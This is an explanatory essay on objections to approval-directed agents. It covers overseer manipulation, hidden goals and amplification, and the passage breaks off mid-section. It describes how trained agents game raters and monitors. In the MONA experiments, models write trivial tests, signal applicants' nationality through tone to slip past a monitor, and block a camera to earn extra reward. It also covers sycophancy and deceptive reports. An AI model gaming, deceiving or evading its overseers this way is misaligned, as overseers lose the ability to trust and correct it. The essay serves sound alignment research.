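# Objections to approval-directed agents: manipulation of the overseer, hidden goals and dependence on the overseer's competence

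## What an approval-directed agent is and why it was thought safer

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that takes, at each step, the action it expects a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in learning theory, proposed it in an essay of 1 December 2014. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong reposted the essay in November 2018 as part of a series on his wider research programme, so discussions from that year often concern a text written four years earlier.

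Christiano wrote the essay in response to a worry about goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected effect on some outcome. If the designers specify that outcome slightly wrongly, a capable agent has a reason to resist correction, since correction would make the outcome less likely. Most researchers had asked how to give such agents the right goals, but Christiano asked whether useful agents need to be goal-directed at all.

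### The rule, and two others

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the copy of the essay on a site for explanatory articles, the overseer is a human named Hugh and the agent is named Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Write R(a) for the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give action a after such consideration, and E for the expected value given what Arthur knows. Arthur's rule and the two rules that most need to be kept apart from it are then:

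- Approval-directed agent: choose the a that maximizes E[R(a)].
- Goal-directed agent: choose the a that maximizes E[U(outcome) | a], where U measures how good an outcome is.
- Future-approval maximizer: choose the a that maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | a], where each r is a rating the agent will actually receive.

The bar in the last two formulas marks how they differ from Christiano's rule. They score an action by what it causes, either an outcome or a stream of ratings. Under Christiano's rule, Hugh rates the action itself, so making him more generous later does not raise its score.

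Suppose Hugh, the overseer, would give 0.8 to writing an accurate report and 0.1 to sending him a message that persuades him to give every later action a 1. Over ten steps, accurate reports earn 8 points, while the message followed by nine perfect scores earns 9.1, so an agent that maximizes total future approval sends the message. A goal-directed agent sends it if making Hugh easier to influence makes its outcome more likely. An approval-directed agent compares 0.8 with 0.1 and writes the report. The example assumes that Hugh rates the message as he would before it persuaded him, and the dispute over manipulation is largely about whether this would hold in a real system.

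Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, likewise says that these agents maximize approval of individual actions rather than planning to maximize approval overall. He places the idea among remedies for wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. One can stop an agent from rewriting its utility function by using the current function to judge the plan to rewrite it. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, applies the same reasoning to human judges. If the current human evaluates plans, a plan to brainwash the human generally scores badly, because that human is not yet brainwashed.

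When Christiano imagines putting the question to a system that understands ordinary language, he gives Hugh a few hours to consider an action. He worried that much longer reflection might change what Hugh cares about or persuade Hugh that he lives in a simulation. The forum comment *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* offers an analogy from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. AlphaZero makes a first guess at the best next move, then settles on a move after a long search. The approval that counts is like the move chosen after the search, because it is a judgement about the next step made after much thought.

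An agent that follows this rule when playing chess makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win. The Arbital essay puts the limit at the lower of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability, since an action has to look good to both. Christiano still saw several reasons to want such an agent. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while doing something else. The hypothetical Hugh can have assistants, computers and hindsight, and can think about a decision for far longer than the real Hugh could. He can also rate very small steps, such as which branch of a chess game to explore next, and billions of well-judged small steps could add up to much stronger play than his own.

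Arthur's behavior also depends heavily on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends either giving a high rating only to a crossing that Arthur knew to be safe or making the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, Hugh could give 1 to the correct choice, 0 to a crossing that ends in collapse and 0.999 to needless caution. Crossing would still have an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put would have one of about 0.999, so Arthur would stay. A well-meaning Hugh who assigns ratings carelessly can therefore produce a reckless agent, even without any deception.

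### The advantages Christiano claimed

One advantage is that actions are easier to judge than futures. Specifying a good goal for a powerful agent requires, in principle, evaluating whole futures, including worlds very unlike our own. An overseer who judges actions needs to know only what the agent knows. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the original essay, illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh, the overseer, doesn't need to find out which box holds it. He only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it given the evidence that Arthur, the agent, has. Arthur will then choose as well as that evidence allows. Judging actions this way is much easier than evaluating whole futures, though it gets harder as the agent learns more.

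Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals after a glance, Arthur would, on Christiano's account, merely behave lackadaisically, and people would soon notice unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed the problem. A goal-directed agent with a carelessly written goal, by contrast, may work against its users and hide that it is doing so. The argument is persuasive when errors from inattention are spread evenly over actions, but weaker when a few bad actions get very high ratings by mistake, because Arthur chooses the action with the highest rating.

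Approval-directed agents were also thought less likely to lock in mistakes. A goal-directed agent may permanently keep a mistaken goal, a bad theory of rational choice, or a poor way of handling infinite quantities, because nothing in it favours changing them. Arthur, being approval-directed, has few such commitments. If Hugh would approve of revising Arthur's reasoning, or even of replacing Hugh with a better overseer, Arthur makes the change. Similarly, an approval-directed agent that believes it could do more good by staying on will still shut down if its user, on reflection, would rate shutting down more highly. Christiano conceded that this approach leaves the problem of self-doubt to the overseer without explaining how a reasoner should doubt itself.

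Arbital's *Act based agents* groups approval-directed agents with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that do what the user would prefer in the short term. In it, Christiano argued that such agents can be safe even if they understand people only roughly. An agent with a very vague grasp of human beings could still guess that they would not approve of being killed. He described a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations around the correct interpretation of human wishes. An agent anywhere inside that crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which leads it toward the correct interpretation over time.

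Two objections to the crater appear in the comments on the Arbital post. Christiano reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a system predicting humans to form a generalization such as "people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility", get the utility slightly wrong, and recommend something lethal. Christiano replied that a human would find this prediction comically bad, and that the only real question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error. Ryan Carey argued that the crater may well exist for actions sampled from roughly the range of things people do, but that an agent that optimizes will search for extreme cases nobody foresaw. Carey's objection seems harder to answer, because Christiano's rule picks the highest-ranked action, and a model of Hugh can be right about nearly every action and still be wrong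 about the one it ranks first.

### What worried Christiano himself

The Arbital essay closes with three concerns. The first is whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. The second is whether programmers could define approval by examples alone, or whether they and the machine would first need a shared vocabulary. Christiano was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he ranked as probably the most important, is whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. The agent has to predict the overseer's ratings, and the part of it that makes those predictions might pursue goals of its own. Christiano's proposed remedy was internal approval-direction, which applies the same rule to the agent's steps of reasoning, but he guessed that the answer "depends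 on how AI plays out".

Later writers have kept returning to the first two questions. *Stable Pointers to Value II* asks how anyone could trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how such a system could compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes makes both questions more specific. He argues that a working agent might evaluate plans billions of times, so a learned model must replace the human, and its judgments can drift from the human's. And if the agent is inventing new technology, a faithful model of today's supervisor will be unable to interpret many of the plans.

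### Amplification

Christiano proposed to address the shortage of competent overseers through amplification, in which a person works with many copies of the current AI to form a stronger overseer. In his toy example, an AI cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The AI answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is roughly six times more soluble. Together they have answered a question the AI could not answer alone. Developers then train a new, faster AI with the combined system as its overseer, give copies of the new AI to the person, and repeat. At each round the overseer should stay ahead of the agent in training. In the discussion under Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*,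 Christiano describes this as getting "an oversight process smarter than the system we are training", and adds that even without amplification the overseer need be only slightly less smart than the system. Amplification is a way to supply Hugh, the overseer, and is separate from the approval rule, so a reader can accept either without the other. Byrnes accepts only the approval rule, because he thinks the amplification algorithms would not work very well, and he wants to rescue approval-direction from them.

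### How training on ratings compares

Among current systems, language models trained on ratings are the closest to Arthur. In the usual method, people or other models judge a system's responses, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its responses score higher. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the general approach as learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizing it. As in Christiano's proposal, nobody writes down a goal, and a judge's opinion of behaviour guides the system. But Arthur consults a prediction of Hugh's rating whenever he acts, whereas a trained language model responds with whatever dispositions past ratings strengthened. The ratings also usually come from quick judgements rather than hours of thought like Hugh's. Developers often reward a long series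 of actions for its final result, or for passing an automatic check such as a software test, which pushes the system toward pursuing outcomes or later rewards. Myopic training, in which each action is reinforced only by its own rating, is closer to Christiano's rule.

Evidence that a trained model flatters or misleads its raters is therefore evidence about one way of building an Arthur, not about the rule itself. This offers limited reassurance, because Christiano came to expect agents to be built that way. In 2014 he described a version that learns approval purely from examples, but said he was less comfortable with it and would not want to use it where the stakes were high. By the 2018 repost he had added notes saying that the idea could probably work for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps, and that such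 systems most resemble the version that learns from examples. He had also withdrawn his earlier view that a search treating agents as black boxes probably could not produce approval-directed ones.

### The critics

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI alignment for many years, objected in the discussion that followed the essay's first appearance that one of its claims was too strong. Christiano had written, about the version that learns from examples, that Arthur, unlike AIXI, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes its total future reward.

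Yudkowsky published the longest critique in March 2018, with Christiano's replies set between the paragraphs. In it he criticized amplification. He doubted that many small, well-meaning agents add up to a large well-meaning one, and that a machine could imitate people closely enough to inherit their good intentions. Those doubts concern how the overseer, Hugh, is produced, so they don't apply to an approval-directed agent with some other source of oversight. But he also predicted that a powerful system trained to win high ratings from weaker judges would learn to exploit them. That objection applies directly to approval-directed agents, at least when developers train them on ratings.

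## Whether the agent would deceive or manipulate its overseer

Yudkowsky's prediction rests on an argument that applies to any system built to score well with a judge. The overseer's rating depends on how an action looks to him, and some actions look better than they are. A strong search over possible actions will find some of these, and the agent will take one of them because it takes whichever action has the highest expected rating. This is approval gaming, which means choosing an action because the overseer rates it above its real worth.

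Nobody in the debate denies that overseers make mistakes, so the argument is mostly about how the agent searches for actions. Suppose the overseer would rate the best honest action 0.7 and would mistakenly rate one possible action in a million 0.9. An agent that considers a hundred random actions has about a one in ten thousand chance of finding such a mistake, while an agent that considers ten million should find about ten. The overseer is equally reliable in both cases, but the stronger agent will nearly always act on one of his errors. Christiano accepted this point in the discussion under the 2018 repost of his essay, where he wrote that even a dumb process for generating actions will, if it searches far enough, find some that Hugh, the overseer, misjudges. He added that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the actions.

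Critics have worried about several failures. An agent might act now to raise its later ratings. It might choose a single action whose description misleads the overseer. Or training might produce behavior that exploits a flaw in the overseer's judgments, even though the agent never reasons about attacking the overseer. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others.

### Grooming the overseer

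Overseer manipulation means changing the overseer's beliefs, values or situation so that ratings rise. For example, suppose an agent has two steps left. If it does honest work, its overseer, Hugh, rates it 0.7 now and 0.7 at the next step. If it spends the first step manipulating him with compliments and one-sided information, he rates it only 0.5 now, because he partly notices the manipulation, but 1.0 at the next step. A future-approval maximizer adds up the ratings and manipulates him, because that totals 1.5 and honest work totals 1.4. An approval-directed agent compares only the ratings for the current step, so it does the honest work, which gets 0.7 instead of 0.5.

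Whether Arthur, the agent, would groom Hugh depends on when Hugh rates the action. In the version of the proposal that learns from examples, Hugh can rate an action after Arthur takes it, and Arthur predicts that rating. Christiano noted that this prediction depends on Arthur's predictions of his own behaviour, because what Arthur does now affects what Hugh says later. If the grooming has already worked by the time Hugh rates it, Hugh may give it 1.0, and then an approval-directed agent would groom him too. Wei Dai thought Christiano had claimed too much for this version.

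### A single action that misleads its judge

Suppose the agent can also submit a misleading report, which Hugh would rate 0.9 although it is really worth 0.1. The approval-directed agent chooses it over the honest work without needing to plan ahead, and its indifference to later ratings can even make things worse. If Hugh discovers the deception at the next step and gives 0.3 to whatever comes then, the report earns 1.2 in total, against 1.4 for honest work. The prospect of discovery therefore deters an agent that maximizes future approval, but not one that considers only the immediate rating of 0.9.

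Christiano's rule gives some protection because it uses the rating Hugh would give after considering the action at length. A few hours of checking, perhaps with assistants, would lower his rating of many misleading reports to 0.1. But if there are misleading reports that this checking would not expose, a strong search will find them.

One commenter on the repost took this to an extreme by imagining a computer with unlimited power and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For each action Arthur could take, the computer shows a simulated Hugh a detailed description and gives him a dial to record his approval. The commenter thought it obvious that this procedure would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

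Christiano answered that the procedure will find a manipulative sequence only if it searches over sequences and has Hugh approve each one as a whole. If it searches over individual actions, it looks for ones that Hugh approves of. He also pointed out that the brainwashing would happen when someone described the sequence to Hugh, and that carrying out the sequence need not have any bad consequences.

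The first answer narrows the search a great deal, since one small step gives much less room for persuasion than a long plan. But a step can be large. If the action is a forty-page report, its description is also forty pages long and has plenty of room to mislead. The second answer is less comforting than it sounds. If an action wins because of its description's effect on Hugh's mind rather than its merits, nothing makes it likely to be useful, and Hugh can no longer screen out harmful actions.

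Yudkowsky described a similar failure in amplification. He imagined a large collection of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, who together might end up running a clever search for whatever won their own approval. If someone trained a system much smarter than these people to get high scores from them, he wrote, he would "by default expect it to hack" them, since they "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can together carry out a badly aimed search, and that "we're back to square one" if they do, but he didn't think this has to happen. He thought people might be able to break intellectual work into small enough pieces that the whole gains ability without any such search, and he wanted to settle the question by experiment.

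Christiano means to avoid such a contest by keeping the overseer more capable than the agent, so the remark counts less against his design than against a version that uses ordinary human raters throughout.

### Flaws that training finds

Christiano mainly hoped that the overseer could stop attacks on itself by being smarter than the agent and seeing some of its reasoning. An attacker normally has the advantage of choosing where to strike, but an overseer who can watch the agent think can look for the attack the agent has chosen. He added that the overseer should inspect each action before it is carried out, though he conceded that some attacks might do their damage during the inspection.

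Wei Dai objected, in a discussion of Christiano's ideas about designing rewards, that watching the agent think doesn't help if the agent isn't thinking about an attack. If a line of thought on an unrelated subject happens to make the overseer give a mistakenly high rating, training will strengthen that line of thought. An overseer who inspects the agent's reasoning will find no plan to deceive him, because the agent has none. For example, if raters prefer answers that contain precise figures, training could produce a model that reasons its way to precise figures, whether or not they are accurate, without thinking about the raters.

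The reply apparently came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Dai attributes a post on "mechanistic corrigibility" to his correspondent, and Hubinger published *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) as evhub. He called the problem a real concern and offered several partial remedies. An amplified overseer could inspect successive versions of the model during training, notice a flaw as it developed, and have developers retrain from just before it appeared. The overseer could also reject a model it was unsure about, so it would not have to recognize every attack. Many attacks would exploit something the agent knew and the overseer didn't. Informed oversight would block these, because it aims to give the overseer everything the agent knows that bears on an action's worth. Hubinger worried more about attacks that the model itself planned, because he expected the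 training process to be much less clever than the model it produced.

Dai objected that ruling out one class of attack helps little unless one can list all the classes. He argued that a simple training process with enough computing power could still find every flaw eventually, and that future training methods might be far from simple. He asked what looking for attacks would involve, and Hubinger answered that this was the hard part and "still a very open question".

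Hubinger and Dai then found that they had been discussing different systems. Hubinger was picturing a model that learns its answers by imitating an amplified overseer, with a separate signal to check that its workings are transparent. Dai understood that Christiano and Ought, a research group working on related ideas, meant to train the answers themselves by reinforcement learning on the overseer's evaluations. Hubinger mostly agreed that this was harder, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about going beyond imitation. Dai concluded that the earlier replies had addressed "a different and easier problem". His objection therefore went largely unanswered for systems trained to maximize ratings, where it matters most.

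Dai had suggested another remedy, a quantilizer, which settles for a fairly good action instead of searching for the best one. This weakens the search, but the system also passes up the best honest plans, and Dai did not know how cautious it would need to be. Christiano hoped to rely mostly on security amplification, which means building an overseer that is harder to exploit than the human it starts from. By his own account, this removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human and leaves those introduced by the learning process. Dai worried that the method itself could add flaws, because whoever breaks each task into sub-tasks can make mistakes.

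### Letting the present overseer judge the plan

In Demski's arrangement, the present human evaluates each plan, which fixes the timing problem in the grooming example. The present Hugh rates grooming 0.5, however enthusiastic he would be after being groomed, so an agent that uses his present rating has no reason to groom him.

Byrnes argued in 2026 that people already work this way when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty, partly because someone he greatly admires thinks honesty is important. Alex would love to be praised by that person, and he could probably win the praise by tricking them into thinking he is honest. But when he considers the plan, he imagines his idol being appalled by it. The plan feels bad to him before he acts on it, so he drops it. Byrnes attributes this feeling to a hypothesized innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes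 thoughts pleasant or unpleasant according to how an admired person would regard them.

In the example, the imagined judge sees the plan as Alex himself understands it, including the intention to deceive. In the case of the misleading report, a judge who reads only the finished report gives it 0.9, while a judge who sees the plan "write a report that hides the bad results" gives it a very low score. This arrangement can therefore block grooming and deliberate deception in a single action, provided that the agent's own understanding of its plan reaches the judge. It offers much less protection against Dai's kind of failure, where the agent's reasoning contains nothing that a judge would recognize as deceptive.

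A commenter asked Byrnes how anyone would correct an imagined judge whose approval had drifted away from what is good, since there is no feedback from the real world. The commenter also doubted that fictional or historical role models explain much of what people do, and thought that people who work on philosophy or strategy mostly want the approval of living colleagues. Byrnes replied that he was interested in what a brain can do, even if it rarely does it. Some people, he wrote, act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care most about will despise them for it. This supports the claim that such a motive can exist in an intelligent agent, but it does not show how to build an agent that has it, and Byrnes says he has no plan for doing so. He also allows that Alex might deceive his idol anyway.

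### An experiment with myopic training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) directly tested Christiano's own approach to grooming, which is to judge each action only by the rating it receives. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), they tried a form of myopic training. They describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar conceptual aim.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its reward plus the rewards that follow it:

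- Ordinary training: choose the action that maximizes r₁ + E[r₂ + r₃ + … + rₙ].
- MONA: choose the action that maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This estimate accounts for the action's later effects, so the agent's training doesn't need to. The overseer must make the estimate using its own judgement, not by observing what the action led to.

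Farquhar and colleagues define "reward hacking" as undesired behaviour that gets a high reward, and call it multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Grooming is a multi-step hack, while the misleading report is a single-step one. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its present situation and its present rewards, but not future ones. They point out that present rewards include the approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

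The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards for each step, so any difference in results came from how far ahead the training optimized, not from better supervision.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage of the problem, and the first model was rewarded when its program passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. This model earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The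 pattern held across ten random seeds. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the models to act as bad programmers to leave room for improvement during training.

The second environment involved decisions on invented loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a miss, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinarily trained model scored higher, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality,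 the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box delivered, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA did not learn to do this. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed this behavior, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering it.

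These are small settings in which the researchers knew what the hack would be, and the two that used language models lasted only two steps. The researchers also built an environment in which two models bid against each other in auctions, and expected ordinary training to produce collusion. Instead, the models tried various ways of coordinating but settled into the same ordinary bidding as under MONA. The researchers blamed the learning set-up and left the environment out of the main results. The experiments are good evidence that myopic training removes a multi-step hack when ordinary training would produce one, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one.

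The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval for a summary on the decision a frozen copy of a model then made from it. The model in training soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy used nationality without being told of it. Hacking returned even though the training was still myopic, because the approval now depended on results.

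Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, followed this up by testing what happens when the approval comes from a learned model instead of a perfect one. In the data released with the original work, which Heath used without retraining the agents, ordinary training ended with the agent hacking 91.5 percent of the time, against 0 percent for MONA with perfect approval. He then trained simple classifiers to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference as the approval. His best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. He had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most of his results come from a single run. As he says, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result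 leaves open whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect learned overseer once the agent becomes competent.

### Flattery and deception in trained models

MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming environment, a model could still write code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns stored answers, which takes no planning across steps. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as another example. A chatbot trained on human ratings may tell users what they already believe instead of what is true, as Sharma and others reported in 2023, and each flattering reply earns a high rating without depending on later replies. Farquhar and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies, one by Wen and others on models that learn to mislead people through training on human feedback, and one by Williams and others on manipulation and deception by models optimized for user feedback.

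In the more recent case of the loan model, a trained system got a misleading document past a monitor. The case is weaker evidence that the monitor taught the model to hide things. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that training encouraged the model to mention nationality, the ordinarily trained model still left it out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training. Training added an incentive to get the information through to the decision, and the model found a way that the monitor missed. This is close to what Dai described, since a rewarded habit can deceive an overseer without any visible plan to deceive.

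Reward hacking has also spread to systems that use tools and act over many steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a tool because the procedure requires it but make no real use of the result. It lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by such agents.

To counter flattery, Liang and others proposed in 2025 that raters see simulated outcomes of an AI system's actions before rating them. In the earlier example, Hugh would see the results of the misleading report and would no longer give it 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues argue against relying on this for much more capable systems, because a rating that depends on outcomes gives the agent a reason to arrange those outcomes, as the frozen-copy experiment showed. They would rather have raters judge actions in advance and use other methods against single-step gaming. But raters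 who judge in advance may reject good actions whose point they can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to expert players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves whose point he could see would probably never have let an agent learn it.

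## Whether long-range goals return inside the agent

An agent that wants only the next high rating can still game its overseer. An agent with aims that reach years ahead is more dangerous because it has reasons to gather resources and resist correction. Christiano proposed approval-direction largely to avoid building such an agent. Critics who expect long-range aims to return have meant different things. Some think that choosing the highest-rated action is already pursuing a goal, while others expect planning to arise inside the part of the agent that predicts ratings. An overseer might also pass on their own long-range aims through ratings. Training on approval might also produce an agent that behaves as its raters like but wants something else.

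### Whether approval is just another goal

One reader of the 2018 repost quoted Christiano's instruction to loop over the possible actions and take the one with the highest expected rating, and asked, "Wasn't the whole point that we want to avoid such goal-direction?" IssaRice collected this and several similar doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One doubter granted that an approval-directed system might learn not to look for ways around its overseer, since the overseer would disapprove of looking. But the doubter had seen no account of the mathematics the system would use instead of picking the top score, and suspected that the result would be much the same.

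An approval-directed agent maximizes a score. People fear maximizers because resources, survival and control help with almost any outcome, but this reason applies only when the score depends on what happens later. If Hugh, the overseer, would give 0.2 to acquiring a second server, nothing the agent later does with the server can raise that score. So the objection shows that the agent will search for Hugh's mistakes, but not that it has long-range goals.

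In a discussion of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an agent that does what a predictor of approval recommends at each step is unlike an agent that training has shaped to maximize a signal. He thought that only a very specific kind of policy pursues instrumental subgoals, and that maximization reliably produces such a policy, which is "vanishingly unlikely" otherwise. He concluded that errors in the predictor would make the agent less useful without turning it against people. A commenter replied that this approach was not obviously more robust than Russell's, because the agent must still learn what it means for a person to consider an action at length, and must start from a correct model of that person. Turner answered that he was claiming only that it would fail more gracefully. His argument applies to an agent that consults a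 separately trained predictor, but not to a model that developers train by reinforcement on ratings, because that training shapes the policy to raise a signal.

Turner later took a much harsher view, classing approval-directed agents as "grader-optimizers", agents that search for whatever an evaluator scores highly. He contrasted an agent that wants diamonds with one that wants its internal diamond-evaluator to output a high number. Training would have rewarded the second agent for anything that raised the number, so it would readily come up with plans such as studying how the evaluator works. The first agent might fool its own evaluator by accident, but its training would not have made it skilled at doing so. Turner's complaint about approval is similar: Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would become skilled at finding actions that fool his model of Hugh.

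Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did not accept the classification. Turner had written a short sample program for the kind of agent he preferred, and it too proposed changes to a plan, scored them and kept the improvements. Shah said he had no coherent concept of a grader-optimizer that would include approval-directed agents but exclude Turner's program. He also pointed out that if the danger comes from what past training rewarded, one has to explain how Turner's preferred agent would acquire good values. For example, a child whose parents try to teach the value of hard work might come to value challenge for its own sake and enrol in harder and harder courses as their grades fall.

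Turner suggested that he and Shah mostly disagreed about difficulty. Assuming developers had built the kind of agent they intended, he rated getting good results from a grader-optimizer "extremely hard" and guessed that Shah would call it "very hard". With an agent that holds values directly, he rated it "hard" and guessed that Shah would too. Shah seems right that little follows from the label. Whether Arthur is practised at fooling Hugh depends on how developers trained him, and two agents that follow the same rule can have been trained quite differently.

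### Whether predicting a rating needs planning

One argument, which goes back to Yudkowsky in 2008, is that predicting a person very well requires choosing what to attend to and think about, and that these choices must serve a goal. If so, a good enough predictor of Hugh has goal-directed parts even if the rule for choosing actions is harmless.

A goal of this kind can be narrow. A chess program chooses which lines to explore to find a good move, and its goal doesn't involve anything off the board. The worry becomes serious if the predictor can make its task easier by changing the world, for instance by making Hugh more predictable, or if it models people in such detail that the models have goals of their own. IssaRice quotes a warning that such simulated agents "might try to break out of the system". In the long run, goal-seekers inside the predictor might override the approval rule that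 surrounds them.

Christiano's remedy was internal approval-direction, which applies the approval rule to the agent's own steps of reasoning. Suppose Arthur has to predict how Hugh would rate signing a contract. He could reread Hugh's old letters, compare similar contracts, or run a detailed simulation of Hugh's day. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each step, takes the one with the highest rating, and repeats this until Hugh would rate stopping more highly than going on. An ordinary predictor would instead take whichever step it expected to improve the prediction most. Christiano argued in the essay on Arbital that if Hugh's ratings are coherent, steps he approves of add up to behaviour he approves of, just as steps that each serve a goal add up to behaviour that serves it.

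He thought this would also prevent the agent from gaming Hugh's approval. To find an action that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly, the agent would have to use reasoning Hugh approves of, and Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes.

The remedy leads to a regress, because to decide whether Hugh would approve of a calculation, Arthur has to perform another calculation, which would also need approval. Even moving data from one register to another would need approval, and working out Hugh's opinion of that requires moving data. Christiano replied that goal-directed agents have the same problem and nobody thinks it stops them from pursuing goals. They take their lowest-level steps because a programmer wrote them or because a simple heuristic recommends them, and the heuristic is kept because it has served the goal. An approval-directed agent could likewise follow heuristics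 without thinking about Hugh, so long as it chose and refined them to produce actions he approves of.

This answers the logical objection, but it means Hugh never directly judges much of the reasoning. Another difficulty is that there is far more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of. Christiano conceded this, though he thought approval could sometimes be easier to learn. For example, he had recently written a function to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, using a crude rule that worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some examples "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice.

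A commenter on the repost objected that internal approval-direction would only move Hugh's errors "one level down". Whether that helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps of reasoning, and Hugh has a one in ten chance of wrongly approving each step. If his mistakes are independent, he approves all five steps once in 100,000 cases. If a single false belief causes all five mistakes, he approves them one time in ten, which is no better than checking the finished plan once with the same error rate. Christiano also acknowledged that an agent made of approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considered this an advantage because it lets the agent exceed Hugh, but it also means that Hugh could approve every part and still not recognize what the whole agent is pursuing.

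In his reply to the commenter, Christiano said that internal approval was "not really relevant for prosaic AGI", meaning advanced AI built with roughly today's methods, which was the kind he had come to expect. For these systems, he no longer relied on internal approval to address what he had once ranked as probably his most important concern.

Yudkowsky doubted that an overseer could judge steps of reasoning. He argued that much of human intelligence lies below the level of words. Someone who can reason aloud about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it lacks part of general intelligence. An overseer would therefore have to judge steps like "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and he argued that nobody can see from the outside what makes such a step intelligent or safe. He thought that anyone able to inspect these steps for safety would already know enough to build a safe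 system directly.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a neutral process could learn to reproduce human judgement faithfully. Gradient descent has no aims of its own, so one can treat it as neutral, but he expected it to copy human judgement only roughly, with odd exceptions that a powerful search would find. He thought anything strong enough to copy that judgement faithfully from labelled examples would be too powerful to assume neutral. He was discussing Christiano's wider plan of repeated training and amplification, but the doubt also applies to any approval-directed agent that learns its model of Hugh from examples.

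Christiano answered that the methods don't need to work the first time, because researchers can test them on smaller systems whose failures do little harm. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that solutions to alignment would keep working as AI systems grow, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90 percent confident that they would not. His reply addresses whether the engineering can succeed, but not how anyone would know that a very strong learning process was neutral.

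### Aims borrowed from the overseer

Christiano advised Hugh to give an action a higher rating if he expects better consequences from it. A Hugh who cares about the distant future will then rate actions by their effects on the distant future, and Arthur will act accordingly. Let U measure how good Hugh considers an outcome, and let the subscripts H and A mark expectations based on what Hugh and Arthur know:

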